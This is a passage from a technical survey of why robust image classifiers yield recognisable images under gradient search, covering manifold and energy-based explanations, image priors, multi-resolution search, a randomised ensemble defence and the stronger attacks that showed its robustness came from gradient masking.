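This explains why the search has to use larger structures, but not why those structures should look like an ostrich. Tsipras and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues argue that people also ignore small pixel changes, so a classifier that does the same will tend to use features more like ours. That is plausible as a tendency, but plenty of large structures predict a class without being part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues found an example when they trained a classifier against L-infinity attacks to tell horses from zebras. A search from a zebra towards "horse" did not give a plausible horse, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. Blue sky is a large, robust feature that no small pixel change can remove. (Training with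 an L2 budget gave much better horses.)

The explanation also doesn't account for distance. Adversarial training constrains the classifier within an L2 distance of about 1 to 3.5 from a training photograph, but the searches move the image by 40 or more. Engstrom and colleagues remark that training with such small budgets changes the network's behaviour everywhere, but they don't explain how.

### Directions on and off the surface of natural images

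Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on where natural images lie among all possible images. Nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a head slightly, lead along this surface to other natural images, but most lead off it to images that no camera would produce.

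One proposed explanation is that robust classifiers respond much less to changes off the surface of plausible pictures than to changes along it. The gradient then points mostly along the surface, so each step of a search turns the picture into another plausible picture. With a standard classifier, the gradient points largely off the surface, and the steps add noise.

For small changes, these two properties are mathematically the same. If f is a class's output and u a small amount of random noise, then

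f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · u

where ∇f(x) is the gradient. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change in f is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only off the surface, the average is σ² times the squared length of the off-surface part of the gradient. The ratio of the two averages measures how strongly the classifier responds to off-surface noise, and it equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the share is 16/25, or 64%. Cutting the off-surface part to 1 lowers it to 10%.

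This theorem restates robustness to off-surface noise in terms of gradients and does not by itself give a cause. The explanation depends on two other claims, that robust training shrinks the off-surface part of the gradient and that the remaining part looks meaningful to people.

For the first claim, Srinivas and colleagues consider a simple form of robust training that adds a penalty for the squared length of the gradient. The penalty splits into a part along the surface and a part off it. The training photographs all lie on the surface, so the classifier's output has to vary along it to tell them apart. Training should therefore shrink the gradient off the surface first, because this doesn't make classification worse, whereas shrinking it along the surface does.

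The experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks trained by several robust methods at many strengths, and a second network estimated the surface around each photograph. Without robust training, the classifiers responded more to noise off the surface than along it. As robust training got stronger, their response off the surface fell steadily, while their response along it hardly changed. At very high strengths, the response along the surface also fell and accuracy dropped sharply, as the argument predicts.

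The resemblance between the gradients and a generator's idea of the class also peaked at a middling strength and then declined. More robustness is therefore not always better for recognisability. (In the extreme, a classifier that gives every image the same output is perfectly robust, and a search on it can't even begin.)

The second claim is harder to test. Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with directions computed by a diffusion model, using a similarity measure called LPIPS, rather than asking people to judge them. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of similarity between ordinary pictures, but it uses the internal features of AlexNet, which is itself easy to fool. Of the gradients they show, the ones that score well do look more like objects.

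They argue that the best possible classifier would respond only to the parts of an image that carry information about the class. To test this, they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, where it carried no information about the digit. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for an adversarially trained network. But when there are many varied classes, the background often carries information about the class too, so even the best possible classifier would respond to it, which fits well with the blue sky behind the horses.

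Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training produces off-surface robustness. Their theorem also describes gradients only at natural images, so it doesn't apply to the first steps of a search that starts from a grey square or noise.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that staying on the surface does not guarantee a meaningful change. They point to earlier work in which image generators produced natural-looking pictures that still fooled a classifier. To find changes that alter a standard classifier's label, they therefore use a generator and also measure the distance between pictures with a robust network's internal features. In their experiments, this gave more meaningful changes than measuring distance with pixels or a standard network's features. The method depends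 on robust features tracking what people see, and its success is some evidence that they do, though the generator contributes a good deal to how the pictures look.

### The classifier as a model of images

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed another explanation, which treats the classifier as if it had learned how probable each image is. It borrows from energy-based models, which assign low "energy" to probable inputs and high energy to improbable ones.

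In softmax, each class y contributes exp(z_y), where z_y is its score. One can read this quantity as proportional to the probability of meeting that image together with that class. Then, for a fixed class,

log p(image | y) = z_y(image) + constant

and raising the score of "ostrich" is the same as moving towards images that are more probable among pictures of ostriches. If the classifier had learned these probabilities correctly, a search from a grey square would have to end in something like an ostrich.

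Ordinary training does not correct the image probabilities that a classifier's scores imply. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every class's score for an image leaves the predicted labels and the training loss unchanged, but it can enormously change the image's implied probability. A standard classifier can therefore label photographs very well even if its scores imply that some kinds of static are highly probable images of starfish.

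The energy-based reading therefore needs another reason why robust training would make the implied probabilities more sensible. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) provides part of that reason for classifiers trained on noisy images. As the noise increases, the training loss changes at a rate that depends on how the classifier's gradients line up with the directions in which the data become more probable. Training with noise therefore involves the distribution of the images as well as their labels. The comparison by Srinivas and colleagues is also relevant, because the diffusion model independently estimates the directions in which images become more probable, and the gradients of moderately robust classifiers resemble that estimate.

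The more recent evidence is about robustness and generators, and only indirectly about search results. Huang and colleagues found that among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, robust accuracy correlated weakly with how similar a classifier's internal features were to those of a diffusion model. When they encouraged this similarity during adversarial training, the robust accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network rose from 71.31% to 72.03%, and the gains on ImageNet were between 0.65 and 2.37 percentage points.

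Diffusion models learn by removing noise from pictures, so any network trained on noisy pictures might have helped. As a control, Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same design to classify noisy pictures instead of cleaning them up, and used its features as the guide. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion model's features and 63.35% with no guide. Learning to produce images therefore seems to give a network features that it doesn't get from learning to label them. But the improvements are small, and Huang and colleagues did not search for target classes from blank images, so it is unclear whether the resulting classifiers would also give more recognisable pictures.

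They also examined Gorton and Lewis's 2025 proposal that attacks may exploit superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions that represent them overlap. An attack could slightly activate many unrelated features that together add up to a strong signal for the target. Gorton and Lewis reported that adversarial training makes a network's features easier to separate, and more so with larger budgets. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency when they used diffusion models to make ImageNet classifiers more robust. With less overlap, a search for "ostrich" would have to activate features that belong to ostriches. This is compatible with the other two explanations, which concern which features the network uses rather than how it stores them.

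### Recognisable results without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether recognisable pictures come from some detail of adversarial training, in which case they would reveal little about robustness in general. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust in another way. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs each copy through a network and averages the outputs. The average changes slowly as the image changes, so researchers can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the label.

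The researchers smoothed an ImageNet network with noise of standard deviation 0.5 (half of the full range from black to white) and ran targeted searches with an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. They judged by eye that the results looked like the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network. A standard network gave grainy versions of the start image. The pictures from the smoothed network often lacked overall coherence. One picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes, much like the repeated parts in the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

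The search tended to scatter features of the target across the picture when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, and to draw one whole object when it was 1.0. More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate, so here recognisability rose with robustness. But the noise also blurs out fine detail during the search, because a pixel pattern that works on only one noisy copy disappears in the average. The two effects are hard to separate in these classifiers because the averaging is part of the classifier.

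These results support the claim that robust classifiers give recognisable pictures, but they don't test the converse, that a classifier which gives recognisable pictures must be robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tried to test the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training directly for aligned gradients. They could not use a robust training method to produce these gradients because that would have made the argument circular.

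The researchers added a second term to the usual loss. For every training photograph and every class, this term grows with the angle between the classifier's gradient and a direction chosen in advance. In the simplest versions, that direction points from the photograph towards the average image of the class, or towards the most similar training photograph in that class. In another version, a diffusion model supplies the direction. The classifier never sees an attacked or noisy image during training.

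Ganz and colleagues first checked by eye that large targeted changes to test images now produced features of the target class. They then attacked the classifiers and found them much more robust than standard ones, and in some settings about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Classifiers with better aligned gradients were also more robust, and adding the term to adversarial training improved robustness by up to 5.25%.

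This is good evidence that aligning the gradients in this way causes robustness. It is weaker evidence that any classifier whose search results are recognisable is robust, because the training term also controls the gradient at every training photograph for every class. Another classifier could give equally recognisable pictures for a different reason, and a prominent case of this appeared in 2024.

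### A defence whose attacks look like their targets

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. They suspected that people are hard to fool partly because the eye constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. So their classifier receives four versions of each picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and slight random changes to contrast and colour.

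The other half of the defence uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small classifier to each layer and found that an ordinary attack fools only the last few. When an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of the inner layers still label it a dog. The researchers therefore combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which first shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then takes each class's third-highest score across the layers, so one confidently wrong layer can't decide the outcome.

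They tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A combination of three such models reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained classifiers at the time reached 73.7% and 42.7%. Even in 2026, the best CIFAR-100 result Huang and colleagues report for their own method is 37.43%, so 48% without adversarial training would have been remarkable.

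The search results seemed to support these numbers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image, with all three colour values at 128, and took 400 gradient steps towards a target class. They did this for three networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Network | What the search produced from grey |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet152 with multi-resolution input | Clear pictures of the target |
| The leading adversarially trained network | Suggestive patterns, but not real images |
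| Standard ResNet152 | Noise |

The descriptions are the researchers' own, but they printed four pictures for each of the 100 classes, so readers can check that they did not select the best. They also tested some of the pictures on the other networks. All three labelled the multi-resolution network's apple an apple. The standard network labelled its picture of a girl a girl, and the adversarially trained network labelled it a woman. Pictures made for the other two networks got the target label only from the network they were made for.

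Searches from photographs gave similar results. One turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and another used the white of a cloud as snow on a mountain. (A multi-resolution search can also produce recognisable pictures from ordinary networks, without any change to the network.)

Fort and Lakshminarayanan worked from what they called the interpretability-robustness hypothesis, which holds that a classifier will be hard to fool if people can usually make sense of the changes an attack on it produces. They took their results as support for the hypothesis. If it were true, a few pictures made from a grey square could replace a lot of difficult testing.

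### How the defence failed

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replied in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024, revised 2025), concluding that the defence suffers from gradient masking. A gradient-based attack follows the local slope of the loss. If that slope does not lead towards the nearest image that would fool the classifier, the attack fails even though such images exist, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

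Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found it covered in sharp spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when they kept the random shifts and noise the same every time, and averaging over many random versions also smoothed the loss. CrossMax makes attacks harder too, because the third-highest score for a class may come from a different layer after every small change, so progress against one layer is easily lost.

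They also checked whether the original test was strong enough to find failures. They retrained the defended network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misclassified image within the budget, then ran the original attack. It found one only 60% of the time.

For their own attack, they trained the defence with its published code and used 100 test images from each dataset. They used a copy of the network that takes a plain average of the layers, instead of using CrossMax, to find misleading images, then tried those images on the real defence. The table shows how robust accuracy fell as they added each improvement to the attack.

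| Attack (L-infinity budget 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Using the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second strong attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

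The robust accuracy fell from about 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, these figures are uncertain by a few points, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger versions of the defence or those with added adversarial training, because the code and models were not public. Adversarial training would probably give those versions some real robustness, but the hypothesis is about classifiers like the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

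The first version of the reply had a serious error of its own, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages and measured the change at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original photograph, so the total change could be ten times the budget. The corrected version includes a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. For one of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues now also save the finished images and check them with an independent program. The defence still fails against changes that stay within the budget.

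ME-Net, an earlier defence that reconstructs each picture from incomplete data before classifying it, also had gradients that people could interpret. It too turned out to have little robustness when researchers designed attacks for it. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying, because attacks tailored to them often succeed.

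The plots of the loss suggest how a search can turn a grey image into a clear picture of an apple even when the classifier masks its gradients. Before the reply, such pictures had looked like evidence against masking, because the search needs useful gradients to produce them. Averaged over the random changes, the loss has a fairly smooth overall shape with small spikes on it. A search of 400 steps with no tight limit on how much it changes the image can follow the overall shape, but an attack that may change each pixel by only 8 brightness levels has to find its way among the spikes. The spikes may even help the pictures, since a search that can't exploit fine patterns has to use coarse ones.

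The hypothesis also has a logical weakness, because a recognisable picture shows only that one way of changing an image to the target class uses visible features of that class. Robustness requires that no small change of any kind can reach the target class, including changes the search never tried. Within the budget, Zhang and colleagues' attack found some changes that were interpretable, such as one that made a cat more like a dog, and others that meant nothing to the researchers.

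In the grey-image test, the adversarially trained network, which had a robust accuracy of about 43% on CIFAR-100, produced only suggestive patterns. The multi-resolution network produced clear apples, but the defence built on it kept only about 14% accuracy under the stronger attack. Ranking the two by their pictures would therefore give the wrong order of robustness.

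## Changing the search: recognisable images from the same standard classifier

Researchers have also obtained recognisable images without robust training, by keeping a standard classifier's parameters fixed and changing how they search for images. Most of these searches use an image prior, a constraint or preference that favours natural-looking images. The gradient still comes from the classifier, but the prior also shapes the image, so it isn't obvious whether what people see in it comes from the classifier or the prior.

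### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

An early prior was a preference for small pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the target's score before softmax, ‖I‖ is the L2 length of the image and λ sets the strength of the preference. They had trained their ImageNet network on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end. By their own inspection the results were understandable, with different aspects of the class's appearance combined in one picture.

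They maximised the target class's score rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Maximising the probability gave them less clear pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from scores, but they suspected that the reason might be that softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, makes the search harder.

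The L2 penalty does little to prevent speckle. For a linear classifier with weights w, the image with the highest penalised score is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. The four-pixel classifier from the first section would still produce its checkerboard, which would get fainter as λ grows. To discourage speckle, a prior has to take neighbouring pixels into account.

Blurring the picture after every step of the search directly suppresses fine patterns. A one-pixel checkerboard fades to grey, while a large patch of colour remains. But as Olah and colleagues note, blurring also weakens real edges.

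Another technique is jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each gradient calculation. Many networks have layers that skip positions, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient that are tied to the network's fixed grid. Stripes that alternate at every pixel fall to one eleventh of their strength when averaged over the eleven whole-pixel shifts from −5 to +5, because the six odd shifts reverse their sign and the five even shifts don't. The same averaging hardly changes a patch 50 pixels wide.

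Adding random noise at each step works in a similar way. If the search averages the gradient over many noisy copies, it becomes the same search that Kaur, Cohen and Lipton ran on smoothed classifiers, so adding noise to the search can also be seen as changing the classifier.

These simple priors tend to produce fragments. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) compares seven methods on the class "bell pepper", and several of those with hand-designed priors produce scattered pieces of pepper rather than one whole pepper. The starting image can also affect the result. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gets more realistic colours by starting from a mean image, so those colours are not evidence of what the classifier has learned.

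### Searching over waves or over a generator's inputs

Olah and colleagues also changed what the search adjusts. They described the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and rescaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. Photographs have much more energy at low frequencies, so after this rescaling a step of a given size changes the broad gradations far more than the ripples. They similarly replaced red, green and blue with three combinations that are uncorrelated in the training photographs.

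This rewriting, called a Fourier parameterisation, can still represent every image and leaves each image's score unchanged. It changes the direction in which the score rises fastest, so when many different images score highly, it can change which one the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it led the search to a different image or only to the same image faster. They usually combined it with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Most of their pictures show features inside a network called GoogLeNet, but the same search works for a class score.

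A learned generator is a much stronger prior. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues restricted the search to pictures that a second network, the generator, could produce. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The search adjusts the generator's input numbers, using the classifier's gradient passed back to them through the picture. Many of the results look almost like photographs.

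The pictures were best when the target classifier was CaffeNet itself and got worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The generator may suit some networks better than others, so differences between pictures may not reflect differences in what the classifiers have learned. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its target and how recognisable it was. If a high score doesn't make a picture recognisable, the prior must be responsible for much of how recognisable the pictures are.

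### The multi-resolution search

The multi-resolution search gets recognisable pictures without a generator. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, whose multi-resolution defence appeared in the previous section, turned the same idea around and applied it to the search on ordinary networks. Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed it further in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. The image is a sum of components:

image = start image + enlarge(P₁) + enlarge(P₂) + … + enlarge(P₂₂₄)

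Each Pᵣ is a colour picture of r by r pixels, and "enlarge" stretches it smoothly to 224 by 224. P₁ is one colour spread over the whole image, P₂ has roughly one colour for each quarter, and P₂₂₄ has a separate value for every pixel. The search updates all 224 pictures at every step. Fort and Whitaker pass the sum through the function tanh, which keeps it within a fixed range.

The components contain about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image. P₂₂₄ alone could produce any picture, including the static that an ordinary search finds, so the method can still produce noise, but is less likely to.

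This happens because the gradient for one value in Pᵣ is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it affects. Ignoring the smooth blending at the edges, a value in P₈ covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. Suppose that each pixel's gradient has a consistent part of 0.1, because the whole block should be bluer, and an erratic part that varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 1. At a single pixel, the erratic part is typically ten times as large as the consistent one. Summed over the block, the consistent part is 78.4, while the erratic part, if independent between pixels, has a standard deviation of only 28 (the square root of 784). The coarse component therefore moves mostly in the direction shared by the pixels' gradients.

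Coarse components also change faster. If brightening any pixel would raise the score equally, the gradient for P₁ is 50,176 times that for a single pixel in P₂₂₄. With equal step sizes, the broad layout forms before the fine detail has changed much, so later changes to the detail must raise the score of an image that already contains large shapes.

Noise and shifts strengthen the effect. In their search on ImageNet classifiers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and shifted the picture by up to five pixels. The noise obscures any pattern that depends on exact pixel values, but it changes the average of a 784-pixel block by only about 0.02.

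This account is incomplete. Fort and Whitaker say they have no full theory of why the method works, and some CLIP models fail to produce good pictures for no obvious reason.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed what each device adds by searching a CLIP model for an image that matches the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". They introduced the devices one after another and described the results themselves:

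| Search | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Full-resolution pixels only | Complete noise |
| With random noise added | A hint of structure in a noisy pattern |
| With random shifts as well | Interpretable shapes of buildings |
| With all resolutions from 1 to 224 as well | A clear picture |

Buildings appeared before the extra resolutions were added, so random shifts and noise account for a fair part of the improvement. The experiment used one text and added the changes in only one order, so it doesn't show how well the extra resolutions would work alone.

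### Pictures from ImageNet classifiers and from CLIP

For class labels, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the search on seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers at once, minimising their loss on the target class for 50 steps. They judged that the pictures looked like their targets. They also asked the chatbots GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced what the pictures showed, and got the right answer for all eight.

That check is weak evidence that people would recognise the target, because a chatbot can evidently make the same errors as another model. The same paper includes a photograph of a turtle altered to match the text "a cannon", using only OpenCLIP models. With changes of up to 30 brightness levels per pixel value, three of four chatbots, including GPT-4, described a cannon.

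Using seven classifiers also makes the search less dependent on the quirks of any one network. But using several networks doesn't guarantee a recognisable image, since some of the patterns that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved in 2014 fooled three networks at once. The prior probably does more than the number of networks to make the images recognisable.

The CLIP pictures allow a cleaner comparison with earlier results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from uniform grey and took 300 steps towards a text's embedding, which produced recognisable pictures from OpenCLIP models for texts such as "a photo of a sailing boat on a rough sea". Gupta, Pandya and colleagues had searched OpenCLIP with scattered dots, and it matched nearly blank images to their captions. Models of the same kind therefore give high similarity both to recognisable scenes and to dots that mean nothing to people, and which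 of the two a researcher finds depends on the search.

Images from Direct Ascent Synthesis can be recognisable without being realistic. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) ran the method on 10,000 captions of everyday photographs and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better). The method scored 161.8 with one CLIP model and 121.6 with three, while GLIDE, a trained image generator, scores 12.2. A search on raw pixels scored 140.1, and its pictures also had by far the highest CLIP similarity to their captions. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute that similarity to overfitting, which one would expect from a search that exploits the model's quirks.

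Their own method replaces the pixels with a small network that computes a colour from each pixel's coordinates, rather like the pattern-generating networks of 2014. The search adjusts this network layer by layer, from coarse features to fine ones, and leaves CLIP unchanged. When they let all the layers change at once, stripes appeared almost immediately, and the distance on 1,000 captions rose from 107.1 to 185.1. The order in which a search adds detail can therefore greatly affect the result, even when the same model supplies the gradient.

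The full version of this method starts from a blurred photograph with a caption similar to the text and pulls the result towards the embeddings of other photographs. A plain version starts from random values and uses no photographs. It scored 92.7 on the 10,000 captions, compared with 72.5 for the full version (lower is better). The photographs therefore improved the pictures, but the method beat Direct Ascent Synthesis without them.

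### Natural statistics without natural content

Pictures from the multi-resolution search have roughly the same spectrum as photographs. In a photograph, power falls approximately as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so ripples twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. Ordinary adversarial changes have relatively more power in the fine ripples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present the natural spectrum as a strength of the method, as do Fort and Whitaker.

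The spectrum is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned. The search moves coarse components faster than fine ones whatever the target, and this alone pushes the result towards such a spectrum. A natural spectrum may also help an image look like a photograph, but it can't make the image show a recognisable object such as an ostrich. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) generated random images with the spectrum, colours and local contrasts typical of photographs, but found that they still lacked the richness of real ones. Randomly placed overlapping circles and squares also have a similar spectrum.

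### What has to come from the classifier

A classifier's confident region for a class is the set of all images that it assigns to that class above a stated confidence. A search finds one image in this region. If a search for an ostrich finds static, the classifier differs from human perception, but it may still have learned something about the shape of an ostrich, because another search on the same classifier may find a recognisable one. Finding that image doesn't remove the static from the region or make the classifier harder to fool, because the parameters haven't changed.

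That the region contains recognisable images is no discovery, since it also contains every photograph of an ostrich that the classifier labels confidently. The informative part is that the search found such an image without being given one. How much credit the classifier deserves depends on what the prior could have supplied:

| Device | What it adds for any target | Can it supply the target's shape? |
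| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 penalty | Lower contrast | No |
| Blurring | Smoothness | No |
| Noise and random shifts | Patterns that survive small disturbances | No |
| Fourier or multi-resolution search | A photograph-like balance of coarse and fine structure | No |
| Average photograph as the start | Typical colours and layout | Partly, if it averages one class |
| Learned generator | Realistic objects, textures and lighting | Yes, for things like those in its training photographs |

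A multi-resolution search works the same way whether the target is an ostrich or a garbage truck. If it produces a feathered shape for one and a boxy vehicle for the other, the difference must come from the classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan varied the target by dividing the target probability between "geyser" and "lakeside" in different proportions. The pictures changed gradually from one scene to the other, and one mixture produced a geyser behind trees at the edge of a lake.

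With a learned generator, the same argument supports a weaker conclusion. The generator has learned from photographs of ostriches, so it can draw a whole one even if the classifier's score depends only on a long neck. The neck would then be evidence about the classifier, but the legs might come only from the generator. Olah and colleagues describe a range of priors, from weak to strong, in which stronger ones give more realistic pictures but can mislead people about what the network responds to.

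### Controls that separate the two

The best control experiment tested the learned generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The researchers used the same generator with all three. The pictures for ordinary classes often showed whole objects with natural colours, while those for altered classes showed cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects. The generator therefore doesn't impose a natural layout on everything, and can produce unnatural features when those raise the classifier's scores.

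From this and their other pictures, they concluded that even the final layer of a classifier captures a great deal of global structure. Three of the same researchers had suggested the opposite in 2014, after seeing the repeated patterns that fooled AlexNet. The newer result undermines the inference that such patterns mean a classifier hasn't learned about layout. But the classifier in the control had separate classes for whole and cut-up objects, so it had to learn about layout to tell them apart, whereas an ordinary ImageNet classifier may not need to learn as much. The experiment shows that the generator can reveal what a classifier has learned about layout, but it is only indirect evidence that standard classifiers have learned much about it.

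In some classes, few training photographs showed the whole object clearly. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs, for example, showed the bus in a standard view. In a related experiment, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues moved the standard-view photographs from five such classes into new classes and trained a new classifier. For the new school bus class, the search drew an entire bus with wheels and windows, while for the old class it still produced partial or unusual views. A fragment in a search result may therefore reflect varied training photographs as well as a weak prior.

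They also tested less accurate classifiers. Networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet labelled 20.2% and 31.5% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the network trained on all of it. The pictures made with these weaker networks were worse but still recognisable. So the classifier affects picture quality, but a good generator can make a presentable picture even with a fairly poor classifier.

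Another useful test is to change the network while keeping the search rule fixed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Discriminative Score Function*, without a target class or an outside generator. They argue that earlier methods use labels or other aids to specify what the picture should contain, so those methods alone can't show how much the network has learned about natural images.

Their method uses the direction in which an image would change the network's parameters if the network trained on it. Near the end of training with a penalty on large parameters, the average loss gradient over the training data roughly balances the pull of the penalty:

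average gradient + ρθ ≈ 0

where θ is the list of parameters and ρ the strength of the penalty. The average gradient therefore points roughly along −θ, which anyone with the finished network can calculate without the training photographs. Starting from noise, the search changes the image until its own gradient points in a similar direction. In place of a label, the loss measures how differently the network represents two randomly altered versions of the image.

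The rule gave different kinds of pictures for different networks. A ResNet classifier tended to give single objects, and DETR, which locates objects in photographs, gave scenes with several object-like regions. DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, gave broader natural-looking structure. Lee and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and the choice of layers also differed between networks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, a fixed prior could hardly explain why a detector gives scenes and a classifier gives objects.

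When they added a target class, the ResNet's pictures of analogue clocks repeatedly showed ten past ten, the time usually set on clocks in advertisements. Pictures of plates included wine glasses. Nothing in the search rule mentions clock hands or glasses, so these details almost certainly come from the training photographs by way of the network. (Whether such pictures faithfully explain how a network handles real photographs is a separate question.)

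An untrained network would be the most direct control for simple priors, because any structure in its pictures must come from the search or the network's architecture. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) raises the question of whether visualisation needs training at all. But one of its main tasks is to reconstruct a given picture from a network's features, so in that task the content comes from the picture. Baradad and colleagues came closer to this control by running a standard feature visualisation procedure on a ResNet-50 with random parameters. They used the results as artificial noise for training other networks, and did not test whether people saw objects in them.

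Fort and Whitaker did not run the multi-resolution search on a random network. The experiment would be simple and seems most likely to produce coloured blobs with a natural spectrum. A second control would be to train a classifier with two labels exchanged, so that photographs of ostriches are labelled "garbage truck". A search for "garbage truck" should then produce an ostrich if the shape comes from the classifier. With CLIP, the text would need a control too, because phrases such as "a beautiful photo" and "detailed" also influence the picture. Viewers who don't know the targets could name what they see in pictures from the trained, random and relabelled networks, which would measure the classifier's contribution much better than inspection by the researchers.

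## How much of image space a classifier assigns to one class

The region of image space that a classifier confidently assigns to one class contains far more images than any targeted search will find. The extent of this region determines how much an unrelated picture must change before the classifier assigns it to the class. For a standard classifier, the change is tiny, and simple arithmetic explains much of the reason.

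### Many small weights add up

Take the four-pixel classifier from the first section and enlarge its image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. It still gives class A a probability of 0.5 at the start, but its weights have an average size of only 0.01. A search now moves every value by 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, in whichever direction favours A. Each value adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score on average, so the total shift is

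150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 15

and the probability of A rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−15)), which is above 0.999999.

The L2 length of this change is about 3.9, or 3% of the distance between two typical photographs. If each value moved up or down at random instead, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.04, which changes the probability by only 0.01. A 32 by 32 image has 3,072 values to add up, so with the same weights the directed change would shift the score by only 0.3.

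Deep networks are roughly linear over short distances, but linearity can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one. On an exactly linear classifier, a single step would work just as well.

### Confidence far from the training data

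Linearity has a more extreme consequence far from any photograph. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network therefore divides input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, each with its own weights.

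They proved that if no piece has identical weights for two classes, then for almost every input x and every ε > 0 there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

p(k | αx) ≥ 1 − ε

In other words, multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some class.

As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from zero. The pieces are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. There are finitely many pieces, so the line eventually stays in one, where each score changes at a constant rate. Suppose A's score there is 2α + 1 and B's is 1.5α + 4. The scores are equal at α = 6, but A leads by 7 at α = 20 and gets a probability of 0.999. "Almost every" excludes the directions in which the leading classes have exactly the same rate.

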